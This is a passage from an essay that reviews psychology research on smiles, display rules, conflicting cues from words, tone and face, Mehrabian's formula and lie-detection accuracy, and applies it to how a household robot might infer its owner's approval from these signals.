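| Experiment | Smiling eyes with enjoyment | Smiling eyes without it | Likelihood ratio |
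|---|---|---|---|
| Krumhuber: natural and posed smiles | 70% | 83% | 0.8 |
| Gunnery and colleagues, reported by Jarrett: two kinds of acted smile | 31% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Girard and colleagues, reported by Spice: spontaneous smiles | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |

All three ratios are close to 1. If an observer who has seen a smile thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is enjoying themselves, smiling eyes would raise that to 63%, based on the figures from Girard's volunteers. A smile without smiling eyes has a ratio of 0.5, which would lower the chance to 43%. The absence of smiling eyes would therefore be more informative, but few of the volunteers' smiles lacked them.

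None of these experiments asked people to hide strong displeasure. Krumhuber's thesis cites one that did, in which Ekman's own group had people watch films of amputations and burns while convincing an interviewer that the films were pleasant. Some of them produced Duchenne smiles even though they rated their happiness at zero, so people can smile with their eyes while masking displeasure.

*Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, by Girard, Shandar and colleagues, offers a good explanation for the early results. The researchers analysed 751 smiles from volunteers who had heard a joke, improvised a song, sat near a dartboard while darts were thrown at it, or held a hand in ice water. An increase of one standard deviation in eye constriction went with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in reported amusement, but this fell to 0.08 once they controlled for how strongly the mouth was smiling.

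People smile more strongly when they are amused, and strong smiles tend to involve the eyes whatever the person feels. Tightened eyes can therefore seem to reveal amusement when they mostly reflect the strength of the smile. Among strong smiles, tighter eyes still went with slightly more amusement, but a model that included both the eye and mouth muscles explained only about 30% of the differences in how amused people felt.

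Observers who judged Girard's videos nevertheless guessed that people with smiling eyes felt more positive emotion. Observers may also notice useful signs beyond the eyes. In Krumhuber's thesis, 52 students rated how genuine smiles looked on a seven-point scale, giving natural Duchenne smiles between 4.4 and 4.8 and posed ones 3.7. Krumhuber and Manstead found that asymmetry, the time a smile spent at its peak and traces of less positive expressions predicted ratings better than the eyes did. People were also worse at distinguishing smiles in still images than in video.

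The same students were bad at recognising moderate amusement. They rated mouth-only smiles 3.5 for genuineness whether the person was amused or posing. An agent trained to reproduce such judgements would underestimate the approval of people who smile only with their mouths when they are pleased.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of Ekman's idea holds up. In *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, Sheldon and colleagues (2021) argue that the smile evolved to show others that a person is in lasting good spirits. They accept that some Duchenne smiles are dishonest, but say these are hard to produce and often detectable. In *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, Krumhuber and Kappas (2022) re-examined the studies that Sheldon and colleagues cited and judged most of them inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They also say that no single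 experiment fully supports the view that Duchenne smiles function solely as signs of positive feeling.

That last objection is too strict, because Sheldon and colleagues had already allowed for exceptions. Krumhuber's raters also gave them some support by scoring posed Duchenne smiles as less genuine. But the claim that these smiles are difficult to fake looks wrong, because 83% of posed smiles in one experiment included the eyes and 71% of people in another could copy a Duchenne smile. Even if Sheldon and colleagues are right about lasting mood, their theory would help an agent very little, because a cheerful owner would smile with their eyes whether the kitchen was good or bad.

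### Expressing a feeling or influencing an audience

The argument about eyes is part of a larger one about what facial expressions are for. In Ekman's account, a few basic emotions each produce a characteristic expression. People then suppress, exaggerate or replace that expression according to display rules, which are social norms about what to show and to whom. An employee who is angry with the boss may smile because the rules of the office require it.

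Neurological evidence gives this account some support. Dawel and colleagues explain that some people with brain damage can pose a smile but don't smile naturally at something pleasant, while others smile naturally but can't pose a smile. Separate systems therefore appear to control spontaneous and deliberate expressions. But the two work together in most people, so Dawel and colleagues think purely involuntary expressions are rare.

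Alan Fridlund proposed that facial displays exist to influence other people. On this view, a person can smile to invite, reassure or appease somebody without feeling happy. Hoque and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fridlund showed people a pleasant video. Those who believed a friend was watching it in another room smiled as much as those who sat beside a friend. Carlos Crivelli and Fridlund later developed this idea into a general account of facial displays as tools of social influence. Krumhuber's thesis cites two results that fit this account well. Preschool children produced more Duchenne smiles after failing at a game than after succeeding, and looked at the experimenter as they smiled. In another study, people who had lost a game showed more of these smiles with a friend than with a stranger.

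Whatever purpose facial expressions serve, a facial movement can identify an emotion only if it usually appears when people feel that emotion and seldom appears otherwise (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019, *Emotional expressions reconsidered*). The probabilities of seeing the movement with and without the emotion form a likelihood ratio, and the first is often low. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people experiencing one of six basic emotions showed the expected face only 22% of the time.

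*More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found that smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight, so a missing smile is poor evidence of displeasure.

The two accounts make different predictions about someone reacting to a machine. The predictions below follow from the theories, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Situation | Feelings filtered by display rules | Displays aimed at an audience |
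|---|---|---|
| A plain machine fails and nobody is watching | The person looks frustrated | The person's face shows little |
| A plain machine does well and nobody is watching | The person smiles | The person's face shows little |
| A machine with a voice fails | The person smiles if they extend politeness to machines | The person smiles to show patience, or frowns to get help |
| A machine fails and its designer will watch the video | The person smiles to spare the designer's feelings | The person uses whichever face will affect the designer |

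The web form can't settle the dispute, because it had a voice and the students knew about the camera. Ekman's supporters can say that the students followed a display rule, and Fridlund's can say that they smiled at an imagined listener. Each theory can explain almost any smile after the fact. In 1990, people who were alone smiled at pleasant films. This seems to support Ekman, as does *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, but Fridlund's supporters can again reply that those people imagined company.

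The first two rows of the table offer a fairer test. Researchers could give people either a broken form or a working one, and convince half of them that they aren't being recorded. If people who thought nobody would see them both smiled and frowned less, that would support Fridlund's account. If they frowned instead of smiling at the broken form but still smiled at the working one, that would support Ekman's.

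Recent work suggests that both sides are partly right. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026), an overview of new research, describes a synthesis of 49 neuroscience articles which concluded that feeling an emotion and expressing it are at least partly separable. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues conclude that people regulate their expressions to varying degrees, so a face does not directly show what somebody feels.

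Both accounts also imply that a smile's likelihood ratio depends on who the person thinks is watching. An agent that visibly watches its owner may therefore change the evidence it collects. The museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions for Super Mario made themselves easier to read, but an owner who feels watched may instead become more polite.

### Differences between cultures and people

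Display rules vary between cultures, so the same smile should have different likelihood ratios in different places. The experiments above can't supply those ratios because Girard's volunteers all lived in the United States, Krumhuber's students were in Cardiff and Hoque's were at MIT. Sheldon and colleagues accept that people's ability to produce and recognise Duchenne smiles may vary with cultural origin.

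Observers also differ across cultures. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker*, a study of smiles after cosmetic treatment for crow's feet, cites research in which people in Japan relied more on the eyes to judge emotion and people in the United States relied more on the mouth. A face-reading system trained on labels from American raters may therefore give too much weight to the mouth when it is used in Japan.

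Individuals within one culture can differ just as much. When Hoque and colleagues plotted the strength of each student's smile over time, a few students smiled far more strongly when delighted than when frustrated. Some began their complaint about the form with a big smile and then hardly smiled again. One had much the same pattern in both states. The clear differences disappeared when the researchers averaged these students with the rest. In Gunnery's study, the same students tended to produce smiling eyes in task after task, and they also reported that they could put on false expressions in daily life.

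Personality may reverse the usual relationship between smiling and feeling. *Psychopathic traits alter facial expression of posed and spontaneous smiles* (2026) links psychopathic traits, at levels below a clinical diagnosis, with longer and more intense spontaneous smiles but less positive self-reported feelings. The evidence on age is less clear. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* suggests that older people's faces may match their feelings less closely, but many of the studies it reviews found no age difference in facial expressiveness.

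A household robot would therefore do better to learn how its owner smiles than to rely on an average. It would need to check the smiles against other evidence of approval, such as whether the owner moves the mugs back. After a few dozen changes to the kitchen, the robot might find that a strong, slow smile means the owner is pleased, or that this owner, like one of the MIT students, smiles the same way at everything.

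## How people interpret words, tone and face that conflict

People usually judge a smile while also hearing the speaker's words and tone of voice. When the three conflict, people have to decide what the speaker feels. Most experiments create this conflict in the laboratory and test which channel people believe, but leave out any reason for it, such as mixed feelings or sarcasm.

### Building a conflict from separate recordings

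The simplest way to make a face and a voice disagree is to record them separately. *Developmental Changes in Decoding Discrepant and Nondiscrepant Nonverbal Cues* (Zuckerman, Blanck and colleagues, 1980) describes how Bella DePaulo and colleagues did this for their 1978 Nonverbal Discrepancy Test. A 24-year-old woman acted out eight scenes, such as expressing gratitude, admiring nature, criticising someone for being late and flying into a jealous rage. The researchers took two-second clips and paired her face from one scene with her voice from another. In half of the 128 pairings, they used her body from neck to knees instead of her face.

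The woman's words would have revealed the scene, so the researchers made them unintelligible. A listener can still hear that she is upset, but not what about. In some clips they filtered out the high frequencies that listeners need to recognise words, which preserves the rhythm of the speech. In others they cut the tape into pieces and joined them in random order, which preserves pitch and loudness.

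Judges then rate how positive each pairing seems overall. The researchers calculate the influence of the face like this:

influence of face = average rating of (positive face, negative voice) − average rating of (negative face, positive voice)

If a judge gives the first kind of pairing an average of 6 out of 9 and the second kind an average of 4 (invented numbers), the influence of the face is 6 − 4 = 2. A score of zero would mean that the face and voice had equal influence, and a negative score would mean that the voice had more.

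This score can't show whether the judge was right, because the woman never looked grateful and sounded jealous at the same moment, so there was no true feeling to identify. In *Video Primacy*, a review of this research, Noller (1985) distinguishes between the channel people rely on and the channel that is accurate, and notes that the two sometimes differ.

The method may also bias results toward the face. Noller cites evidence that filtering makes a voice sound flatter and less active, so judges compare a normal face with a distorted voice. Researchers who use acted messages also often try to put equal amounts of information in each channel, but real conversations may not have that balance.

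### Where 7-38-55 comes from

The most famous figures on conflicting channels come from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967. *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, a teaching summary from Florida International University, describes both. In the first, which he conducted with Morton Wiener, two speakers said nine words in positive, neutral and negative tones. Three words were positive ("honey", "thanks" and "dear"), three were neutral and three were negative ("don't", "brute" and "terrible"). When judges considered both word and tone, tone had more influence on how much they thought the speaker liked the listener.

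In the second experiment, with Susan Ferris, the speakers said only "maybe", again in three tones. Judges heard each recording while looking at a photograph of a positive, neutral or negative face, and the face influenced them more than the tone. Mehrabian then combined the results into one formula:

liking = 0.07 × words + 0.38 × tone + 0.55 × face

Suppose each channel scores +1 for liking and −1 for dislike. For the kitchen owner's kind words, flat voice and smile, the formula gives 0.07 − 0.38 + 0.55 = 0.24, so an observer should think the owner mildly likes the kitchen. If the face is neutral, the total drops to −0.31, even with the kind words, which add only 0.07.

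Popular accounts turned this into the claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, examined the first 100 results of a Google search for the claim. Of the 79 relevant pages, 75 repeated the numbers uncritically, and only one correctly described them as concerning emotional meaning. Textbooks also copy the claim from each other. ROLSI's *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal* (2024) describes tracing it through three generations of books to reach the original research.

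Mehrabian himself has objected to applying his formula to communication in general. He gave Lapakko the example of telling someone which desk drawer holds an eraser, where it would be absurd to credit the words with only 7% of the message. On his web page about his book *Silent Messages*, he restricts the formula to people talking about their feelings and attitudes.

That restriction would not rule out using the formula in a household robot, because approval is an attitude. The better objection is to how Mehrabian obtained the weights. The second experiment used the word "maybe", which expresses neither liking nor dislike, so the words could not influence anyone's judgment. As Lapakko points out, neither experiment compared words, tone and face together. The three weights come from combining two separate comparisons, in which tone counted about five times as much as words, and the face about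 one and a half times as much as tone. Combining them only works if the face keeps the same advantage over tone when the words mean something, and later research found that it does not.

The sample was also small and narrow. Lapakko reports 37 female psychology students in the main study, while University of Minnesota's *Nonverbal Communication*, a textbook chapter from 2025, reports 17 women. Even a perfect replication with thousands of people would only show how observers respond to a photograph and a recording, not how strongly a real speaker's facial expression is related to what the speaker likes.

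### How much weight people give the face

Daphne Bugental and colleagues (1970) filmed actors delivering messages in which the words, the tone and the face could each be friendly or unfriendly. Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues (1982) report in *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception* that when the tone and the words conflicted with each other, the face outweighed either one alone, but it did not outweigh the two together. Judges gave a lower rating to a friendly face with unfriendly words in an unfriendly voice than to an unfriendly face with friendly words in a friendly voice. In the kitchen, the smile and the thanks agree and only the voice conflicts with them, so most observers would probably conclude that the owner was pleased.

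Adults showed the same preference for the face in DePaulo's test. The woman's face influenced judgements of how positive she was more than judgements of how dominant she was, probably because a smile is an obvious sign of good feeling. Her body had much less influence than her face.

The preference for the face was somewhat weaker when the conflict was large, meaning that the face and voice differed in both positivity and dominance. An example is a grateful face paired with the voice of someone complaining about lateness. DePaulo and colleagues suggested that people who notice such a mismatch suspect deception and give more weight to the voice, because they assume that a speaker controls it less well than the face and may reveal a hidden feeling through it, which psychologists call leakage.

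A later experiment supports part of this explanation. According to Noller, researchers told some people that the woman on the tape never lied and others that she lied sometimes or very often. The more people expected her to lie, the less her face influenced them. But even those who expected lies gave her face more weight than her voice.

Children seem to learn to rely on the face. In their 1980 study, Zuckerman and colleagues gave the test to 250 children aged 9 to 15 at a summer camp. On the score described above, the face's influence rose from 1.25 among nine-year-olds to 1.86 among fifteen-year-olds, while the body's stayed around 0.2. The researchers caution that different clips would have produced different scores, so the rise is more informative than either figure.

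The same study provides weaker evidence that children learn to distrust large conflicts. Nine-year-olds gave the visual channel more weight in large conflicts than in moderate ones (0.84 against 0.62), while twelve-year-olds gave it less (0.90 against 1.07). By fifteen the two scores were almost equal, and the overall trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Sex differences are even less consistent. In DePaulo's study, adult women gave the visual channel more weight than men did, especially when judging positivity. At the camp, girls averaged 1.22 on positivity and boys 1.32, and the difference between boys and girls changed clearly with age only for judgements of dominance. An agent inferring approval can ignore these sex differences.

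The sex of the person being judged may matter more. Noller describes work by Bugental's group in which adults took a critical remark made with a smile as neutral, while children took it as negative. A man's smile tended to soften a negative message much more than a woman's did, particularly when children were the judges. Children treated a woman's smile as friendly only if her words or voice were friendly too.

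Some observers may also notice more than they report. In *Sex Differences in Eavesdropping on Nonverbal Cues*, Blanck, Rosenthal and colleagues (1981) measured accuracy rather than influence in the camp children, 109 high school students and 81 college students. Girls at the camp read faces no better than boys, but college women outperformed college men by 0.38 standard deviations. From camp to college, the female advantage in reading tone of voice fell from 0.28 standard deviations to nothing, and the advantage in noticing how far two channels disagreed went from 0.29 to a disadvantage of 0.28.

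Blanck and colleagues suggest that women learn to be polite about signals a speaker did not mean to send. Noller asks whether women still notice those signals but disregard them, or stop noticing them. The data can't settle this. The answer matters to anyone who pays people to label recordings, because asking raters to report slips in the voice works only if they still hear them.

### Why the voice wins in other experiments

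Research on emotional speech seems to contradict this. Boaz Ben-David and colleagues developed the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech, which separates the emotion in a speaker's tone from the emotion in the words. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) summarise the main result, which is that tone often has more influence than the meaning of the words. They add that listeners cannot fully ignore either, even when trying to attend only to the other.

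Tone had more influence in Ben-David's study than in DePaulo's because the two compared it with different cues. Ben-David's listeners, who saw no face, gave tone more weight than words, while DePaulo's judges, who could not understand the words, gave it less weight than the face. Both results fit Mehrabian's ranking, in which the face counts most, then tone, then words.

An experiment that tested words, voice and face together contradicted that ranking. In 1982 Zuckerman and colleagues filmed 60 students describing people they liked, disliked, dominated or submitted to. The students sometimes told the truth about their feelings, sometimes concealed them and sometimes pretended to have the opposite feelings. Nine judges then rated, from 1 to 9, how much each speaker really liked the person described. Because the students had chosen the people themselves, the researchers knew their true feelings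 and could measure how accurate the ratings were as well as what influenced them.

The table gives the average rating for people the students liked minus the average rating for people they disliked. A larger gap means the judges learned more about the students' real feelings.

| What the judges heard | Without the face | With the face |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered speech (tone but no words) | 0.31 | 0.74 |
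| Full speech (tone and words) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The face more than doubled the gap when the judges could not understand the words. When they could, it added almost nothing.

The relative influence of face and tone followed a similar pattern. With filtered speech, the judges' ratings of the combined recording correlated more strongly with their ratings of the face alone (0.24) than with their ratings of the tone alone (0.18). With full speech, the correlation was 0.18 for the face and 0.25 for the tone. This reversal was statistically significant, but all four correlations are low, and they average over truthful and deceptive descriptions and over judgements of liking and dominance. The judges also knew that some speakers were lying, which may have made them trust faces less.

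Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to tone when they understand the words. If so, researchers who removed the words to isolate tone also removed the listeners' main reason for attending to it. Participants in those experiments did rely more on the face than on tone, but this is weak evidence of how people interpret everyday speech.

Which cue people rely on also depends on what they are asked to judge. Noller describes a 1978 experiment in which Howard Friedman combined four facial expressions with four sentences from a teacher to a student. People shown the same combinations relied mostly on the face to judge how friendly the teacher was being, but mostly on the words to judge what grade the teacher would give.

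An engineer collecting labels for a household robot could easily ask the wrong one of these questions. "How positive does the owner seem?" resembles Friedman's question about friendliness, and raters will tend to answer it from the face. Asking whether the owner wants the bathroom rearranged too is closer to the question about the grade. The answers can differ because an owner can be sincerely warm towards a robot and still intend to undo its work, just as a charming teacher can fail a student.

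In some experiments people gave most weight to whichever channel was negative. Friedman found in 1979 that an angry face led to a very negative judgement even when the sentence was positive. In Bugental's 1974 study of conflicts between words and tone, the negative channel dominated when the words were strongly positive or strongly negative, and the positive channel dominated when the words were mild.

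A bias towards the negative makes sense where people are polite. They often have a reason to fake approval but seldom have a reason to fake disapproval, so a frown should usually be stronger evidence of disapproval than a smile is of approval. The taxi experiment, where frowns were more informative than smiles, fits this reasoning.

### Sarcasm as a conflict the speaker wants noticed

A sarcastic tone changes what praise means, so a listener has to do more than choose between the words and the tone or average them. If the owner says "what an absolutely magnificent place for the spice rack" in a flat voice, the listener shouldn't conclude that the owner mildly approves. When praise is sarcastic, stronger praise can be evidence of stronger disapproval, whereas in Mehrabian's formula kinder words always raise the total.

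Bugental's finding about extreme words fits this, since a listener who hears extravagant praise in an unfriendly voice has good reason to suspect the speaker means the opposite. DePaulo's test can't detect the effect because filtered speech has no literal meaning for a listener to reverse.

Besides tone and expression, the situation and shared knowledge can reveal sarcasm. If the robot drops the teapot and the owner says "lovely job" in an ordinary voice, the praise is probably not sincere, because almost nobody wants a broken teapot. Other remarks depend on shared knowledge. "I've always wanted to climb a ladder for the cinnamon" is obviously sarcastic to someone who knows that the owner cooks with cinnamon every day and hates ladders. A visitor, or a robot that arrived yesterday, might need to hear the owner's voice to recognize the sarcasm.

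People who only read a remark can't hear the voice or see the face, and they often lack much of the context. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues reported an experiment in which students sent each other serious and sarcastic statements, either as voice recordings or by email. Listeners identified the intended tone roughly three-quarters of the time, while readers did so a little more than half the time. The senders had expected to be understood about equally well either way. Kruger and colleagues attribute this mistake to egocentrism, because people who write a sarcastic sentence can hear the tone in their heads and forget that the reader can't.

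That is a large loss of evidence. If a listener is right three-quarters of the time about both serious and sarcastic remarks, their judgement that a remark is sarcastic has a likelihood ratio of 3. For a reader who is right 55% of the time about both, the ratio is about 1.2. Users who type sarcastic thanks to a chatbot may therefore be confident that they have complained when they have left hardly any evidence of it.

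But recognition also depends on how many cues agree. The University of Minnesota textbook describes a game in which an adult tells a small child not to hug them, while the adult's voice, face and outstretched arms invite a hug. Two-year-olds laugh and run up for the hug. The much older children in Bugental's research took criticism seriously when only a smile contradicted it. The game is an everyday observation rather than an experiment, but the contrast is plausible. A smile alone could mean that the speaker is joking, or is being polite while criticising, and children seem to need a second cue before they treat unkind words as a joke.

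### Why matching channels are convincing

People also treat agreement between channels as a sign of sincerity. *How verbal-nonverbal consistency shapes the truth*, by ten Brinke and Weisbuch, reports a study of 78 videos in which speakers said they liked somebody, with about half of the speakers lying. Fourteen students rated how consistent each speaker's visible behaviour was with their words. Speakers rated as more consistent had been believed by more of the earlier viewers (r = 0.34), and consistency accounted for about 12% of the variation in belief.

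ten Brinke and Weisbuch argue that a consistent speaker is easier to follow and that people mistake this ease for truth. To test the idea, they delayed the sound by 600 milliseconds in some videos and showed a mixture of delayed and normal ones to 95 people. On a six-point scale of truthfulness, the normal videos averaged 3.79 and the delayed ones 3.63. In a small follow-up, people also found the delayed speakers harder to understand.

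The difference is slight, but it shows that an equipment fault can make a speaker seem less honest. It is weaker evidence about real conflicts between words and face, because the delay changed only the timing of the words and expressions. Viewers might have disliked the badly synchronised videos without perceiving any conflict in meaning. Still, someone who gives sincere praise over a bad video connection may seem less sincere than they are.

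Trusting consistent speakers would be justified if honest speakers were more consistent than liars. In the 78 videos, honest speakers averaged 4.31 for consistency on a seven-point scale and liars averaged 4.10, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but a large one is unlikely because honest people can have mixed feelings and some liars mask theirs well.

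### The channels people rely on and the channels that inform them

The 1982 experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues allows a direct comparison between how much the face and voice influenced judges and how accurately judges could detect liking from each. When judges saw only the face, their ratings separated people the students liked from people they disliked by 0.25 points. When they heard only the filtered voice, the gap was 0.31 points, which was not significantly different. But when the students described people they liked, judges' ratings of the combined recordings correlated more strongly with their ratings of the face (0.26) than with their ratings of the filtered voice (0.18). The judges gave more weight to the face even though, on its own, it had not helped them detect liking any better than the voice.

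People can misread conflicting cues even in close relationships. Noller found that husbands in unhappy marriages relied more on what they could see when interpreting ambiguous messages from their wives, although this gave them the least accurate readings. Other husbands relied more on the voice. The study can't show whether misreading a wife's face harms a marriage or whether an unhappy marriage makes husbands pay less attention to their wives' voices.

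The gap is widest when people try to work out what someone else was thinking and feeling during an ordinary interaction. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast gave judges a full video, the sound alone, a transcript or a silent video, then checked their guesses against what the people in the recordings had reported. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone and then visual cues, which still helped. This is the reverse of Mehrabian's order. When asked specifically about feelings, judges appeared to pay more attention to visual cues.

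That shift may not be a mistake, because faces could be more useful for guessing feelings than for guessing thoughts. The method may also favour words, since people described their thoughts and feelings in words and may have had little reason to hide them while talking. A polite owner's thanks would be less informative. But an agent trained to reproduce observers' ratings would learn to give the owner's smile as much weight as the observers do, even if the smile has nothing to do with the kitchen.

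## The limits of detecting hidden displeasure

An agent that copies human observers will trust polite smiles too much. It might do better to watch the channel its owner controls least. If hidden displeasure always showed in the voice, hands or feet, the agent could ignore kind words and judge the owner's real opinion from those signals. Psychologists have studied this idea for decades, mostly by testing whether people can detect lies.

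### The leakage hypothesis

Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, distinguished "leakage", behaviour that reveals what a person is hiding, from "deception clues", behaviour that reveals only that the person is hiding something. Suppose a robot has rearranged its owner's spice rack. If the owner sneers at the rack for an instant before thanking the robot, the sneer is leakage, because it reveals the owner's opinion. Tearing at a fingernail while saying thanks is only a deception clue, since the owner could be hiding dislike of the layout or a mug they broke that morning.

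The theory predicts where leakage should occur based on how much each part of the body can express. Faces change faster than feet, form more distinct expressions and are harder to hide, since feet are often under a table. Other people watch faces and comment on them, which teaches everyone to monitor their own. Hardly anyone comments on feet, so people neither notice what their feet are doing nor bother to fake anything with them. Ekman and Friesen concluded that people lie best with the face and worst with the legs and feet, with the hands in between.

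The face reacts so fast that a feeling can show on it before the person suppresses it. These brief expressions are now called microexpressions.

A channel that leaks, such as the feet, would help reward inference because its likelihood ratio would stay far from 1 even when the person wanted to hide their opinion, and a household robot could observe it with a camera. But Ekman and Friesen limited their theory to deception in which at least one person has something important at stake, and they explicitly excluded white lies. They wrote that deception is easy when the other person isn't looking for it and would be embarrassed to expose it, as when someone tells an unattractive person that they are beautiful. Thanking a robot for a kitchen you dislike is much closer to that than to their example of a hard case, a murderer's testimony.

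### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The messages they judged typically lasted just under a minute, and half were usually lies. Judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The most accurate of 292 groups of judges averaged 73%.

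Judges were least accurate when they could only watch, at 50.5%, compared with 53.0% when they could only listen and 54.0% when they could do both. Experiments that compared these conditions directly also found that people did worse with silent video, even when the alternative was a written transcript.

Some of the silent videos showed only the face and others only the body, which allows a direct test of the leakage hypothesis. If bodies leak more than faces, people watching bodies should detect more lies, but they didn't. Judges who saw only faces rated truths as more honest than lies by 0.01 standard deviations, while judges who saw only bodies rated lies as more honest than truths by 0.15. The second figure is rough because only nine groups judged bodies alone, but it doesn't support watching the body instead of the face.

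Judges might have failed because they looked for the wrong things. Many people believe that liars avoid eye contact, for instance. *Cues to deception* (2003), by DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying. Liars were somewhat more tense and less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling, but many behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

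In a later summary, Aldert Vrij and colleagues reported that 14 of the 50 cues studied most often differed significantly between lies and truths. The largest difference, 0.55 standard deviations, was in how direct and involved the speaker seemed. The smallest, 0.12, was in how pleasant the speaker's face looked. If the scores follow normal curves, somebody who compared one liar with one truth teller would pick out the liar about 65% of the time from the first cue and 53% from the second.

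In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) asked whether people miss lies because they use bad cues or because good cues are scarce. They used a lens model, which separately measures how strongly each cue is related to lying and to judges' verdicts. The two sets of relationships matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. People said they relied on eye contact, but it was only weakly related to their verdicts (r = −0.15). Judges were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent.

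People's intuitions about who is lying are better than their explanations of them, and the main problem is that liars and truth tellers behave so similarly. Giving an agent's human raters a better list of cues is therefore unlikely to fix the agent. Failure to read a masked feeling is also not always carelessness, because the recording may contain very little sign of it.

### What a judge's suspicion is worth

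Suppose that owners who say "I like it" don't mean it 20% of the time (an invented figure). A judge with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found listens to 1,000 of these statements and flags the ones that seem insincere.

The judge flags 94 of the 200 insincere statements (47%) and 312 of the 800 sincere ones (39%). Only 94 of the 406 flagged statements are insincere, so a flag raises the chance of insincerity from 20% to just 23%. The increase is small because the judge is only about 1.2 times as likely to flag an insincere statement as a sincere one (0.47 / 0.39). The absence of a flag is just as unhelpful, lowering the chance from 20% to 18%.

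An agent that reversed its estimate of approval after every flag of insincerity would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 80% for one that believed every "I like it". More judges wouldn't necessarily help. It would take eight independent flags in a row to raise the chance of insincerity above 50%, and eight people watching the same recording aren't independent, because they all see the same polite expression.

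Truth-default theory holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, which works well in ordinary life because most statements are true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, focusing on people's bias towards believing what they hear, their greater accuracy with truths than with lies, and the experimenters' practice of making half the messages lies.

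Because of that habit, the headline accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies. The same judge would be 58% accurate if 20% of them were lies and 50% accurate if 80% were. The judge's ability to tell lies from truths would be the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is a better guide than accuracy for an engineer whose users are mostly sincere.

The ratio would still change if judges became less suspicious. People in experiments are asked to look for lies, and they accuse 39% of the truth tellers. Someone at home might notice only blatant insincerity, flagging perhaps 6% of lies and 2% of truths. The ratio would then be 3, so a flag would raise the chance of insincerity from 20% to 43%, but the person would miss 94% of the lies, probably including polite ones.

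### Higher stakes and combinations of cues

Defenders of nonverbal lie detection mainly reply that most experiments use trivial lies and that most analyses examine one cue at a time. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) make both arguments in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*. They have a stake in the debate because they work for Humintell, a company that sells training in reading such behaviour, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

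Some evidence suggests that lies are easier to detect when the liar is motivated to succeed. *Cues to deception* found clearer cues in motivated people, especially when their identity, rather than money, was at stake. Matsumoto and Wilson cite a difference of 0.59 standard deviations in voice pitch between lies and truths among motivated speakers, and no reliable difference among the rest. Bond and DePaulo found that lies were slightly easier to detect in experiments that deliberately increased the liar's motivation.

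Motivation to be believed also makes honest people look dishonest. Viewers of silent video judged unmotivated speakers truthful 54% of the time, compared with 47% for motivated speakers. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear being disbelieved start to look like the stereotype of an anxious liar. An agent that treated nervousness as a sign of false approval could therefore misread an employee who likes the office robot but knows that the boss will see the recording.

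In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) used data from 144 groups of liars and truth tellers to test whether lies are easier to detect when speakers are highly motivated or feel strong emotion. For each group, they calculated the correlation between lying and the best weighted combination of at least two cues. It averaged 0.55 for highly motivated speakers and 0.54 for unmotivated ones, and strong emotion made no significant difference either. Only 16 groups were highly motivated, so Hartwig and Bond could have missed a modest effect. One explanation, which they credit to Vrij, is that a police interview frightens innocent and guilty people alike, which hides the difference between them.

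Combining cues helped. The combined cues had an average correlation of 0.52 with lying, but each study had chosen its weights after learning who was lying, so the weights partly fit chance patterns in the data. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would drop to 0.42 with new statements, equivalent to an accuracy of about 68%. That is better than 54%, but it comes from a statistical correction rather than a test on new people. Much of the improvement could come from one good cue, since the best single cue in each study had an average correlation of 0.43.

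Matsumoto and Wilson present this result as evidence for clusters of nonverbal behaviour. But in the average study, about 62% of the cues came from the content of speech or from writing, and only 31% were visible or vocal, so the 68% doesn't measure what faces and voices reveal. The balance between types of cue did not significantly affect accuracy, so nonverbal clusters may still work as well as verbal ones. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge that combinations fitted to one set of data may fail on another.

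The table shows what each level of performance would mean if 20% of statements were insincere. The figures for silent video come from combining Bond and DePaulo's averages for accuracy and for how often judges believed the speaker. Those for combined cues assume equal accuracy on lies and truths.

| Source of the flag | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of insincerity after a flag |
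|---|---|---|---|---|
| People watching silent video | 48% | 47% | 1.0 | 20% |
| People in the average study | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Combined cues, Hartwig and Bond's estimate | 68% | 32% | 2.1 | 35% |

A flag from combined cues would be useful. If it raised the chance that an owner disliked their newly rearranged kitchen from 20% to 35%, the robot that rearranged it might reasonably put off doing the same to the bathroom. It still shouldn't undo the kitchen, since approval would remain more likely. To raise the chance from 20% to above 50%, a detector that was equally accurate on lies and truths would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

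### Microexpressions

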